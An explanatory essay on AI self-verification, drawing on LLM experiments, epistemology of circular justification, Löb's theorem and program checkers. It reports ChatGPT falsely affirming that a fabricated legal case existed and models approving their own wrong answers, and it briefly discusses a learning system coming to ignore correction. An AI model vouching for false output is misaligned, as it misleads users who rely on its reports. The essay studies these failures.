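# Can an AI System Check Its Own Reasoning?

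## What it means for a reasoner to check its own conclusions

In artificial intelligence, self-verification means having a system judge whether its own output is correct. Users ask for it informally when they type "are you sure?", and developers build it into software that reviews a draft answer before anyone sees it. However, the judgment may come from the same process that made the mistake. One response is that checking has to be separate from producing the answer. Another is that checking is often easier than producing, so a flawed reasoner may still do it well.

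A trivial case from August 2025 shows how self-checking can go wrong. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5, the sociologist Kieran Healy published a conversation in *blueberry hill* (2025) in which ChatGPT kept answering, despite several rounds of objections, that "blueberry" contains three b's, when it contains two. The blogger minimaxir (2025) then put the question to a range of models in 274 trials. Most models were right every time, but GPT-5 Chat was often wrong. In one sample it answered three, wrote the word out three times as proof (the last time as "blueberrby"), and put a green tick beside its conclusion. In other samples it started with three, went through the word letter by letter, and corrected itself to two.

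A similar case with more serious consequences reached a US federal court in 2023. The lawyer Steven Schwartz had used ChatGPT for legal research, and his firm filed a submission citing court decisions that the program had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) recounts that Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of them, "Varghese", was a real case. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that it could be found in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. An enquiry outside ChatGPT showed that this was false. The clerk of the appeals court named in the decision confirmed that the court had never issued it, and the citation belonged to another case.

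The way a language model produces text helps explain both failures. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers (often billions of them) set during training and fixed in ordinary use. Tokens probably explain part of the blueberry error, since a model that receives "straw" and "berry" as two units does not receive the letters. minimaxir doubts that they explain all of it, because Healy also tried spellings that break the word into single characters and still got three. The loop has no separate mechanism for checking. When a user asks whether an answer is right, the question is added to the text, and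 the model computes likely next tokens as before.

### Generator, verifier and judge function

The generator is the process that produces a conclusion, proof or answer, and the verifier is the process that judges whether a given conclusion is correct. A single model can fill both roles. A verifier needs a judge function, which is a rule or model that takes a problem and a proposed conclusion and returns a verdict or a score.

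*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) builds a judge function out of the generator itself. Once the model has answered a question, a new prompt asks it whether that answer is correct, True or False. The researchers do not wait for a written reply. They read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words as the next token and compute

score = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

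If "True" has probability 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the score is 0.75, and whoever runs the system decides how high a score an answer needs to pass. A judge function does not need a language model. It can multiply the proposed factors and compare the result with the original number, or run a set of tests on a computer program. These checks are external, meaning that their results do not depend on the generator's beliefs. The court clerk's answer about "Varghese" was also an external check.

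Logicians and computer scientists distinguish the object level, where reasoning deals with the problem itself, from the meta-level, which consists of judgments about that reasoning. When GPT-5 Chat wrote that blueberry has three b's and put a tick beside it, the statement was object-level and the tick was meta-level. These terms describe what a judgment is about, not how it was produced, and the same loop produced both the statement and the tick. Adding a meta-level check therefore does not by itself make the check reliable, and adding a second check on the first only begins a regress, since the second would need checking too.

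### Four meanings of "the same mechanism"

People who object that a model checks its work "with the same mechanism" may mean any of four things, and in practice some of these can be true when others are not.

A reasoner's "own" conclusions may be those produced by the same weights. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with six open-weight vision-language models. Each model answered questions about medical images and then, in a new conversation with no record of its earlier work, judged whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. That might only show that they were lenient, so the researchers also had every model judge the wrong answers of all six without being told which model had produced them. A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when its own weights had produced it, after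 adjusting for how lenient each model was overall and how hard each model's errors were to spot. The models were small, and medical images seem to be a hard case. On the general-domain benchmarks the researchers sampled, the rate of accepting wrong answers was 22 to 34 percentage points lower.

They may mean the same context, which is the text a model processes when it computes the next token. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models respond to an error in their own output and to the identical error from an outside source. The models corrected the outside error far more often, and the benchmark's measure of this gap, the self-correction blind spot, averaged 64.5%. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error restored some of the corrections, so the models did not simply lack the knowledge. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) moves the review into a new session, where the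 text no longer appears as the model's own. It hypothesizes that this removes whatever triggers the blind spot, but it did not measure the blind spot directly. A new session is not enough by itself, since the models in the medical study also had one.

A generator and a verifier can also share training incentives, even when their weights differ. For example, developers might reward a generator for answers that human graders approve, and train a second model to predict the same graders' approval. If an answer contains an error that graders usually overlook, the generator will be rewarded for it and the verifier will score it highly. One set of weights can also learn under two different incentives. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models to judge solutions. Afterwards, even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately, and they also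 became better at judging other models' solutions. This suggests that self-checking is weak partly because models haven't been trained to do it.

Lastly, the complaint may be that generator and verifier make the same errors, whatever the cause. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues in which eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Those models have different weights and come from different companies. Even so, all eight reviews taken together missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified, and the panel of eight agreed with independent human ratings only about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. Letting the models read one another's reviews brought their ratings closer together without bringing them closer to the human ones. (The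 yardstick here is recorded human judgment, which can itself be wrong.)

Checking is unreliable when the generator and verifier have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. Shared weights, context and incentives matter because each can cause these errors. But the reviewing experiment suggests that many correlated errors can remain even after a designer removes all the obvious sharing.

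### The argument for separation

The case for keeping checking apart from generating can be put in four steps:

1. A process with a fault brings that fault along when it evaluates conclusions, its own included.
2. It will therefore approve its wrong conclusions almost as readily as its right ones.
3. Approval that comes almost as readily for wrong conclusions as for right ones is weak evidence that a conclusion is right.
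4. So strong evidence has to come from a process that does not have the fault.

Step 3 is a matter of probability, and the verifier gain calculation below supports it. The dispute is over whether faults carry over into evaluation and how different a "different process" has to be.

Jin and colleagues supply the most direct evidence that faults carry over from answering to checking. To test whether a verifier goes wrong because it has seen the proposed answer and leans towards it, they took questions that a model had got wrong, hid the answer, and had the model solve them again. In 79.0% of cases the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. Hiding the earlier answer did little good when the model misread the image in the same way again.

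*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), by contrast, found that a model's approval was not automatic and depended on how plausible the answer was. When shown wrong answers that it had not produced, the model switched to a different answer in 75% of cases where the wrong answer was plausible, 93% where it was easy to dismiss and 99% where it was unrelated to the question. The model could also tell its own wrong answers from its right ones fairly well, scoring 1.78 on a standard measure of discrimination, on which zero means guessing.

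The two findings conflict less than they appear to. A model's errors are mostly answers to which it assigned a high probability, so it will tend to rate them as plausible when it reviews them. A self-checking model is therefore likely to catch slips and absurdities but miss mistakes that follow from its false beliefs about the subject. The evidence supports about this much, but not the stronger conclusion that self-checking is worthless.

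### Checking can be easier than finding

The main counterargument is that checking an answer can be a different and much smaller task than producing it. Suppose someone wants to find two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 8,051. If they try the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), they fail 22 times before reaching 83, which goes in exactly 97 times. Someone who is told that 8,051 = 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication. Every two extra digits make the search by trial division up to about ten times longer, while the multiplication takes only slightly more work. A checker who is bad at factoring can still do the multiplication, and so can the person or program that did the search.

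Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. A large website takes a team of engineers years to write, but a layperson can quickly see whether it works. Preparation can also create this asymmetry where it did not exist. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests spares a reviewer from reading code line by line.

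NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. For example, the number 83 proves that 8,051 has a factor larger than 1 and smaller than 90. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given a proof. Everything in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that whatever is quick to check is also quick to solve. This is the P versus NP problem. The gap between finding and checking therefore depends on the methods people know, and a better method can narrow it. Anyone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can write it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) and find the factor 83 without a search.

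NP also guarantees efficient checking only for "yes" answers, and a claim that no solution exists may have no short proof. Many questions people ask language models fall outside NP anyway. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Testing a new diet takes years, even though proposing it takes only a sentence.

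Medical images are another of these difficult cases. Jin and colleagues observe that one can check the solution of an equation by substituting it back in, but to check the claim that a scan shows a lesion on the left side, a verifier has to find the lesion again. This repeats the original task, except that the verifier has been given a proposed answer. The researchers then tried to create an easier check. When a model had accepted an answer but reached a different one with that answer hidden, their procedure identified the smallest visible difference between the two. A fresh run of the model then looked only for that feature, without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the false acceptances but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. The improvement is modest, but it came from the same weights that had made the errors. The "different process" required by the separation argument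 can therefore be a different task for the same model.

### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced verifier gain as a measure of how much a verifier helps. It is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all generated answers that are correct. If a generator is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers, then out of 1,000 answers, 600 are correct and the verifier accepts 540 of them. The gain then depends on how many of the 400 wrong answers the verifier also accepts.

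| | Verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers | Verifier accepts 80% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 540 | 540 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 | 320 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 540 / 620 = 87% | 540 / 860 = 63% |
| Verifier gain | 27 points | 3 points |

Both verifiers are equally good at recognising a correct answer. But the answers the lax one accepts are only slightly more likely to be correct than the generator's unchecked answers, and it rejects 60 correct ones.

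For the general rule, write p for the share of generated answers that are correct, t for the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f for the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are correct is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). Subtracting p and simplifying gives

gain = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the verifier accepts some answers, every part of this expression is positive except t − f, which can be positive, zero or negative. The gain is therefore positive exactly when the verifier accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If it accepts both at the same rate, the gain is zero, however strict or lenient the verifier is. If it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate, the gain is negative.

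The same numbers can be used to calculate how strong the evidence from an approval is. Before any check, the odds that an answer is correct are 600 to 400, or 1.5 to 1. An approval multiplies those odds by t/f, which is 4.5 for the strict verifier and 1.125 for the lax one. The lax verifier's approval is therefore weak evidence, which is the concern behind the argument for separation.

The rate f is the share of a particular generator's wrong answers that the verifier accepts, so it is not a fixed property of the verifier. A model that accepts 20% of another system's errors might accept 80% of its own, in which case the two columns of the table describe the same verifier checking two generators. A verifier's overall accuracy cannot settle which column applies. For any system that checks its conclusions, that depends on what the generator and the verifier share.

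## Self-certification in philosophy and logic

Generator and verifier have the most in common when the only evidence that a source is reliable comes from the source itself. Philosophers have studied this extreme case for witnesses, instruments and the senses, and logicians have studied it for formal theories, where they can prove the limits of self-certification.

### The fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, whose car has a reliable fuel gauge. Roxanne does not know that it is reliable, has no reason to think otherwise, and believes whatever it reads. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, spreads the story over ten days. On the first day Roxanne reasons like this:

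1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is correct today.

Roxanne gets the first belief by looking at the gauge and the second by trusting it. On the second day the gauge reads "¼", and by the same reasoning she again judges the reading correct. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings out of ten and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping and considered it illegitimate. He used it to argue against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains why reliabilism seems to permit Roxanne's reasoning. Her eyesight is reliable, so her belief about what the gauge reads is justified. The gauge is in fact reliable, so her belief about how much fuel is in the tank is justified too. It follows from these two beliefs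 that the gauge is right this time, and generalising from many such cases is also a reliable method. If every step is justified, Roxanne has learned that the gauge works without checking the tank.

Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* shows that the problem arises even without the generalisation from ten days. Suppose Roxanne already knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. If she treats a single reading in the same way, she can "prove" that the gauge is always right.

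Titelbaum objects that Roxanne can predict that nothing she observes will count against the gauge's reliability. She starts with no justification for thinking the gauge reliable, but she can also predict that she will end up with one if it is reliable. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation and argues that no correct theory of justification permits one, apart from some odd cases involving memory loss. In his example, a king has heard a rumour that a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell the court about his conquests, truthfully if he has had any and with convincing inventions if he has not. The king will hear tales of conquest either way, so the tales give him no reason to believe the rumour, even though they happen to be true.

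The odds calculation for a verifier's approval gives the same diagnosis. Roxanne's method produces the verdict "gauge and tank agree" with probability 1 whether or not the gauge is reliable. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so ten agreements don't change the odds that the gauge is reliable. If Roxanne instead measures the fuel with a dipstick, and a faulty gauge would match it one time in five by luck, each match multiplies the odds by 5, and ten matches multiply them by almost ten million. Titelbaum complains that philosophers ask for "independent" checks without saying what independence requires. The calculation suggests an answer: a check is useful to the extent that it would probably disagree if the gauge were wrong, so a dipstick marked by copying the gauge would be useless.

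A quicker method than collecting a record, as Roxanne does, is to ask the source whether it is reliable. Barnett imagines Raymond, who has landed on an island of knights, who always answer correctly, knaves, who always answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. Raymond asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" and believes the answer, "yes". If he asked 100 islanders of each kind, all the knights and knaves would say yes, as would about 50 of the fools. Knights would make up 100 of those 250, so a yes raises the chance that an islander is a knight from 33% to 40%. The increase comes entirely from ruling out about half the fools, and the answer doesn't help Raymond tell knights from knaves. The lawyer Steven Schwartz was in a similar position when he asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was a real case.

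Barnett calls Raymond's method "self-verification", a narrower use of the term than in AI, where a model usually judges a particular answer rather than its own general reliability. He argues, with some qualifications, that trusting an unverified source about its own reliability is the same mistake as trusting it on any other subject. Those who disagree have to accept Roxanne's belief that the tank is full and reject a later step. They could deny that the gauge was therefore correct that day, that ten such days add up to ten days without error, or that ten days without error are evidence of reliability, but Barnett thinks each denial has serious drawbacks.

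### Easy knowledge and its alternative

The philosopher Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the difficulty reaches well beyond reliabilism. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) discusses his best-known example. Cohen's son wants a red table and worries that the one in the shop is a white table under red light. Cohen could answer that the table looks red, so it is red, and therefore it is not a white table under red light. The logic is valid, but the son has no reason to be reassured, since a white table under red light would look red too. Cohen calls what he would supposedly acquire this way "easy knowledge".

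According to Cohen, a theory allows easy knowledge whenever it rejects the principle that a source can give someone knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that accepting this principle is not enough if knowledge from the source and knowledge of its reliability can arrive together, because Roxanne might then gain both at the end of the ten days. The principle must also require that she know the source is reliable before she can gain knowledge from it.

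If a source must be certified as reliable before anyone can gain knowledge from it, the certificate has to come from somewhere. A person can establish that a source is reliable only by using that source or another one, and the other needs its own certificate first. Because people have a limited number of sources, they eventually return to one they have already used or run out. Ancient sceptics pointed out this circle, which philosophers call the problem of the criterion. The strict rule therefore leaves nobody knowing anything, but dropping it appears to give Roxanne more knowledge than she should have.

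William Alston, who introduced the term "epistemic circularity", argued that this circularity is probably unavoidable for some sources of belief. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) considers the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Someone can test this by looking, but that relies on sight. So does asking a second observer or using a camera, since somebody has to look at the photographs. Even an ecological theory good enough to predict the bird's position would rest on earlier observations. Arguing that perception must be reliable because it lets people make successful predictions is also circular, since they have to look to see whether the predictions came true.

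Alston calls a source of belief basic if any otherwise convincing argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. Perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are plausible examples. An argument that perception is reliable, for instance, is circular because it relies on perception to establish its premises. It need not be circular in the ordinary logical sense, because its conclusion does not have to be one of those premises.

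Alston also held that such an argument can justify its conclusion, because its premises are justified if perception is reliable and nobody needs to know this beforehand. But he conceded that the same is true of a crystal ball. If it is reliable, its record can be used to show that it is. Alston wrote that an argument of this kind offers "a stone instead of bread", since it doesn't help anyone tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, which is usually why people ask whether a source is reliable.

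Michael Bergmann defends using a source to support its own trustworthiness, except when the person already doubts the source or ought to. Bondy and Delaplante (2011), in *Against epistemic circularity*, report his argument that some circularity is inevitable for anyone who rejects scepticism and thinks that some beliefs are justified without being inferred from others. His example of bad circularity is a juror who doubts a witness called Hank but is satisfied on learning that Hank has claimed to be trustworthy. The juror's doubt covered everything Hank might say, including that claim. This seems right about doubt, but it does not deal with Roxanne, who never doubted her gauge and simply did not know whether it was reliable.

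Bondy and Delaplante reject even the circular arguments that Bergmann allows. In their view, an observation supports a claim only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. For example, someone who has lost their sense of smell to a cold can't tell whether milk is sour by sniffing it. Similarly, a track record that a source compiles for itself looks equally good whether or not the source is reliable, so it is no evidence of reliability.

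A chapter called *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) raises the opposite worry, asking why nobody should be allowed to use a legitimate method to certify its own legitimacy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, took up a version of this question in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). People who defend induction by saying that it has worked in the past are using induction. Creatures with the opposite habit, who expected every past pattern to reverse, could defend their method by pointing out that it had always failed before. Each method passes its own test, and there is no neutral mind to choose between them. Yudkowsky answers that people can only examine their reasoning with the best reasoning they currently have, and that this differs from assuming a conclusion in order to prove it. An earlier post, *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws* (2007), gives the main reason for optimism,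 which is that people have used their flawed brains to discover some of those flaws, such as a tendency towards optimistic beliefs, and to correct for them.

This reply works to the extent that the examination can produce an unfavorable result. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* similarly argues that it is dogmatic to take a witness's word that he is reliable, but that it can be reasonable to judge him by critically reading a long and detailed testimony. A long testimony gives a liar more chances to contradict himself. The philosopher Alvin Goldman also argued that if eyesight failed at random, it would produce many inconsistent beliefs, and people would notice. But a systematic fault might produce beliefs that fit together perfectly.

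The same holds for Roxanne. She can tell her fuel gauge is faulty if it jumps from "full" to "¼" while the car is parked, but not if it always reads a quarter too high. Titelbaum has her brother drive the car or add fuel between readings, so a jump no longer reveals a fault. The language models described earlier show both patterns. GPT-5 Chat sometimes gave two different counts of the b's in "blueberry" and corrected itself. The models that Jin and colleagues tested on medical images usually repeated an error when they answered again, so there was no inconsistency to notice.

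Alston's defence is also limited to basic sources, and a language model is not a basic source for its users, who can check its output in other ways. Schwartz could have asked a court clerk whether the cases were real, and Roxanne could have checked her fuel gauge with a dipstick. Someone who can make an outside check cannot excuse a circular one by arguing that all knowledge is ultimately circular.

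### A theory that tries to prove its own consistency

In logic, the question can be stated exactly. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, and its proofs are finite texts that a computer can check line by line. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the whole numbers, with axioms for addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements.

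In 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so that sentences in a theory of numbers can describe the theory's own proofs. For a theory T, □P stands for the sentence "T has a proof of P". The sentence Con(T), which states that T is consistent, is then ¬□(0 = 1), or "T has no proof of 0 = 1".

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent theory T whose axioms a computer can list and which contains enough arithmetic (Peano arithmetic, PA, is more than enough). Such a theory does not prove Con(T), the arithmetic sentence expressing that T is consistent.

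In 1955 Martin Löb proved a more general result about such theories.

**Löb's theorem.** If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The sentence □P → P means "if T proves P, then P is true", so it states that T's proofs of P can be trusted. Löb's theorem implies that T can prove this sentence only if it can also prove P itself. If T is consistent, it therefore cannot prove □P → P for every P.

The proof uses three facts about provability, which hold for any sentences A and B:

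- (a) If T proves A, then T proves □A, because checking a finished proof is a calculation that T can carry out.
- (b) T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because two proofs can be joined into one.
- (c) T proves □A → □□A, which is fact (a) carried out inside T.

It also needs a self-referring sentence. For any P, Gödel's method gives a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → P). L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". If T also proves □P → P, then every line below is a theorem of T.

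1. □P → P (the assumption)
2. L → (□L → P) (one direction of the equivalence for L)
3. □(L → (□L → P)) (from 2, by fact a)
4. □L → □(□L → P) (from 3, by fact b)
5. □L → (□□L → □P) (from 4, by fact b again)
6. □L → □□L (fact c)
7. □L → □P (from 5 and 6)
8. □L → P (from 7 and 1)
9. L (from 8, by the other direction of the equivalence)
10. □L (from 9, by fact a)
11. P (from 8 and 10)

The assumption that P is true if it is provable is first used at line 8. Before that, T has proved that if L is provable, then P is provable. Combined with the assumption, this gives "if L is provable, then P is true". L is equivalent to that conditional, so T has proved L, and P follows.

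Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(T). If T proved Con(T), then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent T cannot prove Con(T).

The same reasoning shows that a consistent theory cannot prove "whatever I prove is true". That claim amounts to □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true) for every sentence P. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved all of these implications would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. For example, unless Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, it cannot prove that the conjecture would be true if PA proved it. Once PA has a proof of some P, □P → P follows trivially and adds nothing.

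An inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency, because in standard logic a contradiction implies every sentence, including Con(T). Among theories to which Gödel's theorem applies, the ones that prove their own consistency are therefore exactly the inconsistent ones. Reid, the eighteenth-century philosopher, remarked that it would be ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, since he would say yes in either case. Such a theory's proof of its own consistency is worse than uninformative, because it shows that the theory is unreliable.

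A theory's proof of its own inconsistency is not reliable either. One example is PA plus the axiom ¬Con(PA), which states that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is this larger theory, because an inconsistency in it would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Yet the larger theory proves the false statement that it is inconsistent, because it contains all of PA and has PA's inconsistency as an axiom.

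### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out a general certificate, but not the checking of particular proofs. By fact (a), T can calculate whether a given finite text is a valid proof of P. Proof kernels, the small programs that check formal proofs in systems such as Lean, do this without first establishing that the whole theory is consistent. If PA is consistent, then for each particular number it can prove that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but it cannot prove the single statement that covers all numbers. For each finite set of its own axioms, PA can also prove that the set is consistent.

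A reasoner that cannot guarantee all its conclusions in advance may still be able to check them one at a time. Such a check shows only that the steps follow the rules. If an axiom is false, a correctly checked proof can still reach a false conclusion, and a second checker that uses the same axioms will approve it too.

The theorems also do not show that a language model cannot find mistakes in its answers. A model's judgments are not theorems of a fixed formal theory, and a verifier can be useful without certifying that it is always right. It must accept correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, and experiments can test whether it does.

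Some stronger theories can prove that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent. ZF, a standard theory of sets, does so, and PA with its own consistency added as an axiom does so trivially. Neither theory can prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so the same question arises for each of them. Someone who doubts PA also seems unlikely to find ZF reassuring, since ZF can reproduce all of PA's reasoning and much more. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen gave a more informative proof, using quite elementary arithmetic together with one strong principle, a form of induction along an ordering much longer than that of the whole numbers. PA cannot prove that principle, but the elementary part lacks PA's full induction axioms, so Gentzen's method isn't simply PA with something added. It gives someone who doubts PA a different assumption to examine.

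The logician Dan Willard turned instead to weaker theories. *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001) describes consistent systems that prove their own consistency, for suitable definitions of "proof". Gödel's theorem does not apply to them because they contain too little arithmetic and, in particular, cannot prove that any two numbers have a product. Logicians can still construct self-referring sentences such as L in these systems, but at least one of facts (a) to (c) fails, so the proof of Löb's theorem fails too. However, each system proves its consistency simply by citing an axiom which states that all the system's axioms, including that one, are consistent. Willard had to use stronger mathematics, from outside the system, to show that adding this axiom was safe. Adding the same kind of axiom to PA would make it inconsistent, because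 the enlarged theory would prove its own consistency.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). Suppose a system acts only when it can prove in a theory T that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check every proof the successor will ever find, so it would have to rely on the general claim that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. T cannot prove this kind of claim about its own proofs. The system can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory if T proves that theory sound, but each generation would then have a weaker theory than the one before.

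### The regress of judges

When a stronger theory certifies a weaker one, the stronger theory itself needs certifying. The AI researcher Abram Demski encountered the same regress when considering how people could teach AI systems to behave correctly. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski assumes that every kind of instruction may contain errors, whether it comes as labels, rules or examples. Language shows that learning under these conditions is possible, because children become fluent even though the speech around them contains mistakes and nobody can state all the rules of grammar. Demski also notes that people recognise correct usage better than they produce it, and can often correct themselves after saying something wrong.

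For an AI system, the problem begins with its value function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. Developers who write this rule by hand will probably get it wrong. They can have the system learn the rule from people, but then they have to specify how it learns, and they may get that wrong too. If the system learns how to learn, somebody has to specify how it does that. Demski thinks each step makes some progress but leaves a new specification problem one level up.

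Criticism of the system's reasoning also leads to a regress. Sometimes an answer is fine but the method behind it is not, so Demski wants people to be able to give feedback on the process. The natural design has a first level that produces answers and a second that adjusts the first in response to criticism. But if the second level has a fault, no feedback reaches it. Adding a third level to correct the second leaves the third with the same problem. The mathematics system DeepSeekMath-V2 adds one such level, a trained meta-verifier. Demski therefore asks for whole-process feedback, which lets people criticise any part of the system that adapts its behaviour, including the part that handles criticism. Since this implies endlessly many levels, what the system learns at one has to carry over to the others. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is useful at almost every level.

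Demski's proposal builds on the quantilizer, a cautious decision procedure. A quantilizer takes options from a "safe" source, ranks them with a value function that may be flawed, and picks at random from the top fraction. Suppose one in 10,000 options from the source is catastrophic and the quantilizer picks from the top 1%. Even if every catastrophic option ranks that high, the chance of picking one is 1 in 100. In general, if a fraction c of the options is catastrophic and the quantilizer picks from the top fraction q, the risk is at most c/q.

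In the recursive version, each option is a package containing an answer, a value function and a source of safe options. Quantilizing over packages produces new packages, which supply the inputs for the next round. The process continues until another round makes no difference. The final result has no separate top level, and a criticism of any package counts against whatever tends to select packages like it.

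Demski found a gap in this first design, which has no level above the initial collection of packages. If many of those packages have harmful aims, they can select harmless-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappear from the final result, where feedback would have found them. People could criticise the initial packages directly, but the system would not learn anything general from that criticism.

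*Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) revises the design. The packages become question-answering systems, which can also be asked for a value function or a safe source of options. Each system is judged by a different one from an independent run of the process, so no system evaluates itself. Human feedback determines the scoring in the first round, where it is taken literally, but systems in later rounds may interpret it more cleverly.

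Using a separate judge removes direct self-approval but may leave correlated errors. Two systems drawn independently from the same population will both have any fault common to its members. Demski lists a similar problem, in which a poor judge selected in one round helps to choose the next systems, and nothing in the procedure guarantees a correction. There may also be many internally consistent sets of values, most of them bad, that would lead a system to approve of its own values. The bound on risk also gets worse with repetition. In the example above, the first round raises it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If the second round draws on a source with that risk and again picks from the top 1%, the bound rises to 1 in 1, which gives no protection. Demski suggests that better judges might reduce the risk faster than repetition increases it, but has no argument that they would, and ends up doubting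 that quantilizers are the right starting point.

Readers also objected in the comments. One doubted that finding a stable point of the process achieves much unless the starting point is already benign in a strong sense. Another, who was reviewing the posts for the *Alignment Newsletter*, asked why the system should not stop at, say, the fifth level if humans cannot give useful feedback above it. Demski replied that the system should extend what it learns at lower levels to higher ones. Advice on how to reason about probabilities, for example, applies at every level, even if the person giving it never thinks about levels. This seems a fair answer when the advice is general, but it does not explain how anyone would find out that the system had extended it wrongly.

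The reviewer's sharper objection concerned the order of feedback. If early feedback affects how the system interprets later feedback, the system could learn from a few bad early lessons to ignore correction permanently. If order makes no difference, it is hard to see how the system gets better at interpreting feedback over time. Demski proposed restarting training whenever new feedback arrives, so that all the feedback shapes the first round and later rounds reinterpret it. Demski admitted that constant restarts are impractical and offered them as an ideal to approximate. The reviewer still thought that the first few pieces of feedback might lock in a bad interpretation, and the two did not resolve the point.

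Demski and the reviewer also disagreed about whether anyone needs a solution that works at all levels of capability. The reviewer preferred methods that work up to some level, along with ways to notice when they stop working and repair them. For instance, a system could use a safe default in any situation not on an approved list, and developers could lengthen the list over time. Demski objected that this depends on knowing how capable the system is, which its performance may not reveal. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could imitate many kinds of writer, including poor ones, so its output could understate its ability. The reviewer then restated the goal without referring to intelligence, as finding methods that keep working when computing power, model capacity and data grow by a given number of orders of magnitude.

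## Programs that check their own output

In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan began a theory of how to check each of a program's answers without proving that the program is always right. They mainly wanted to catch software faults. Running the same program again can reveal a temporary hardware fault, but a mistake in the code will usually produce the same wrong answer.

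### What counts as a checker

A checker is a program C that receives an input I and another program P, which may be faulty. C can also run P on other inputs of its choice. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, restate Blum's definition. For every P that always halts, every input I and every whole number k that the user picks, two conditions must hold:

1. If P is right on every input, C reports "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.
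2. If P is wrong on I, C reports "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

If program P is right on input I but wrong on some other input, the checker C may report either result. The probabilities come from random choices that C makes as it runs, so they don't depend on which mistakes programmers tend to make. A checker therefore keeps f, the rate of accepting wrong answers in the verifier gain formula, at or below 1/2^k for every program.

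The theory also requires C to be fast. Otherwise, C could meet these conditions by containing a correct program for the problem and comparing its answer with P's, but anyone who had a program they could trust would not need P. As inputs grow, C's running time, excluding the time P takes to answer C's questions, must become a vanishing fraction of the time needed to compute the answer. When the fastest possible running time is unknown, Kompella and Adleman compare C with the fastest known program.

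A checker that follows this rule does not have time to repeat the computation, so it has to use a different method, and a flaw in P's method has no obvious reason to reappear there. The checker's own code may still have bugs, but it is often short enough for a person to prove correct, and one checker works for every program meant to solve the same problem.

### Freivalds' test

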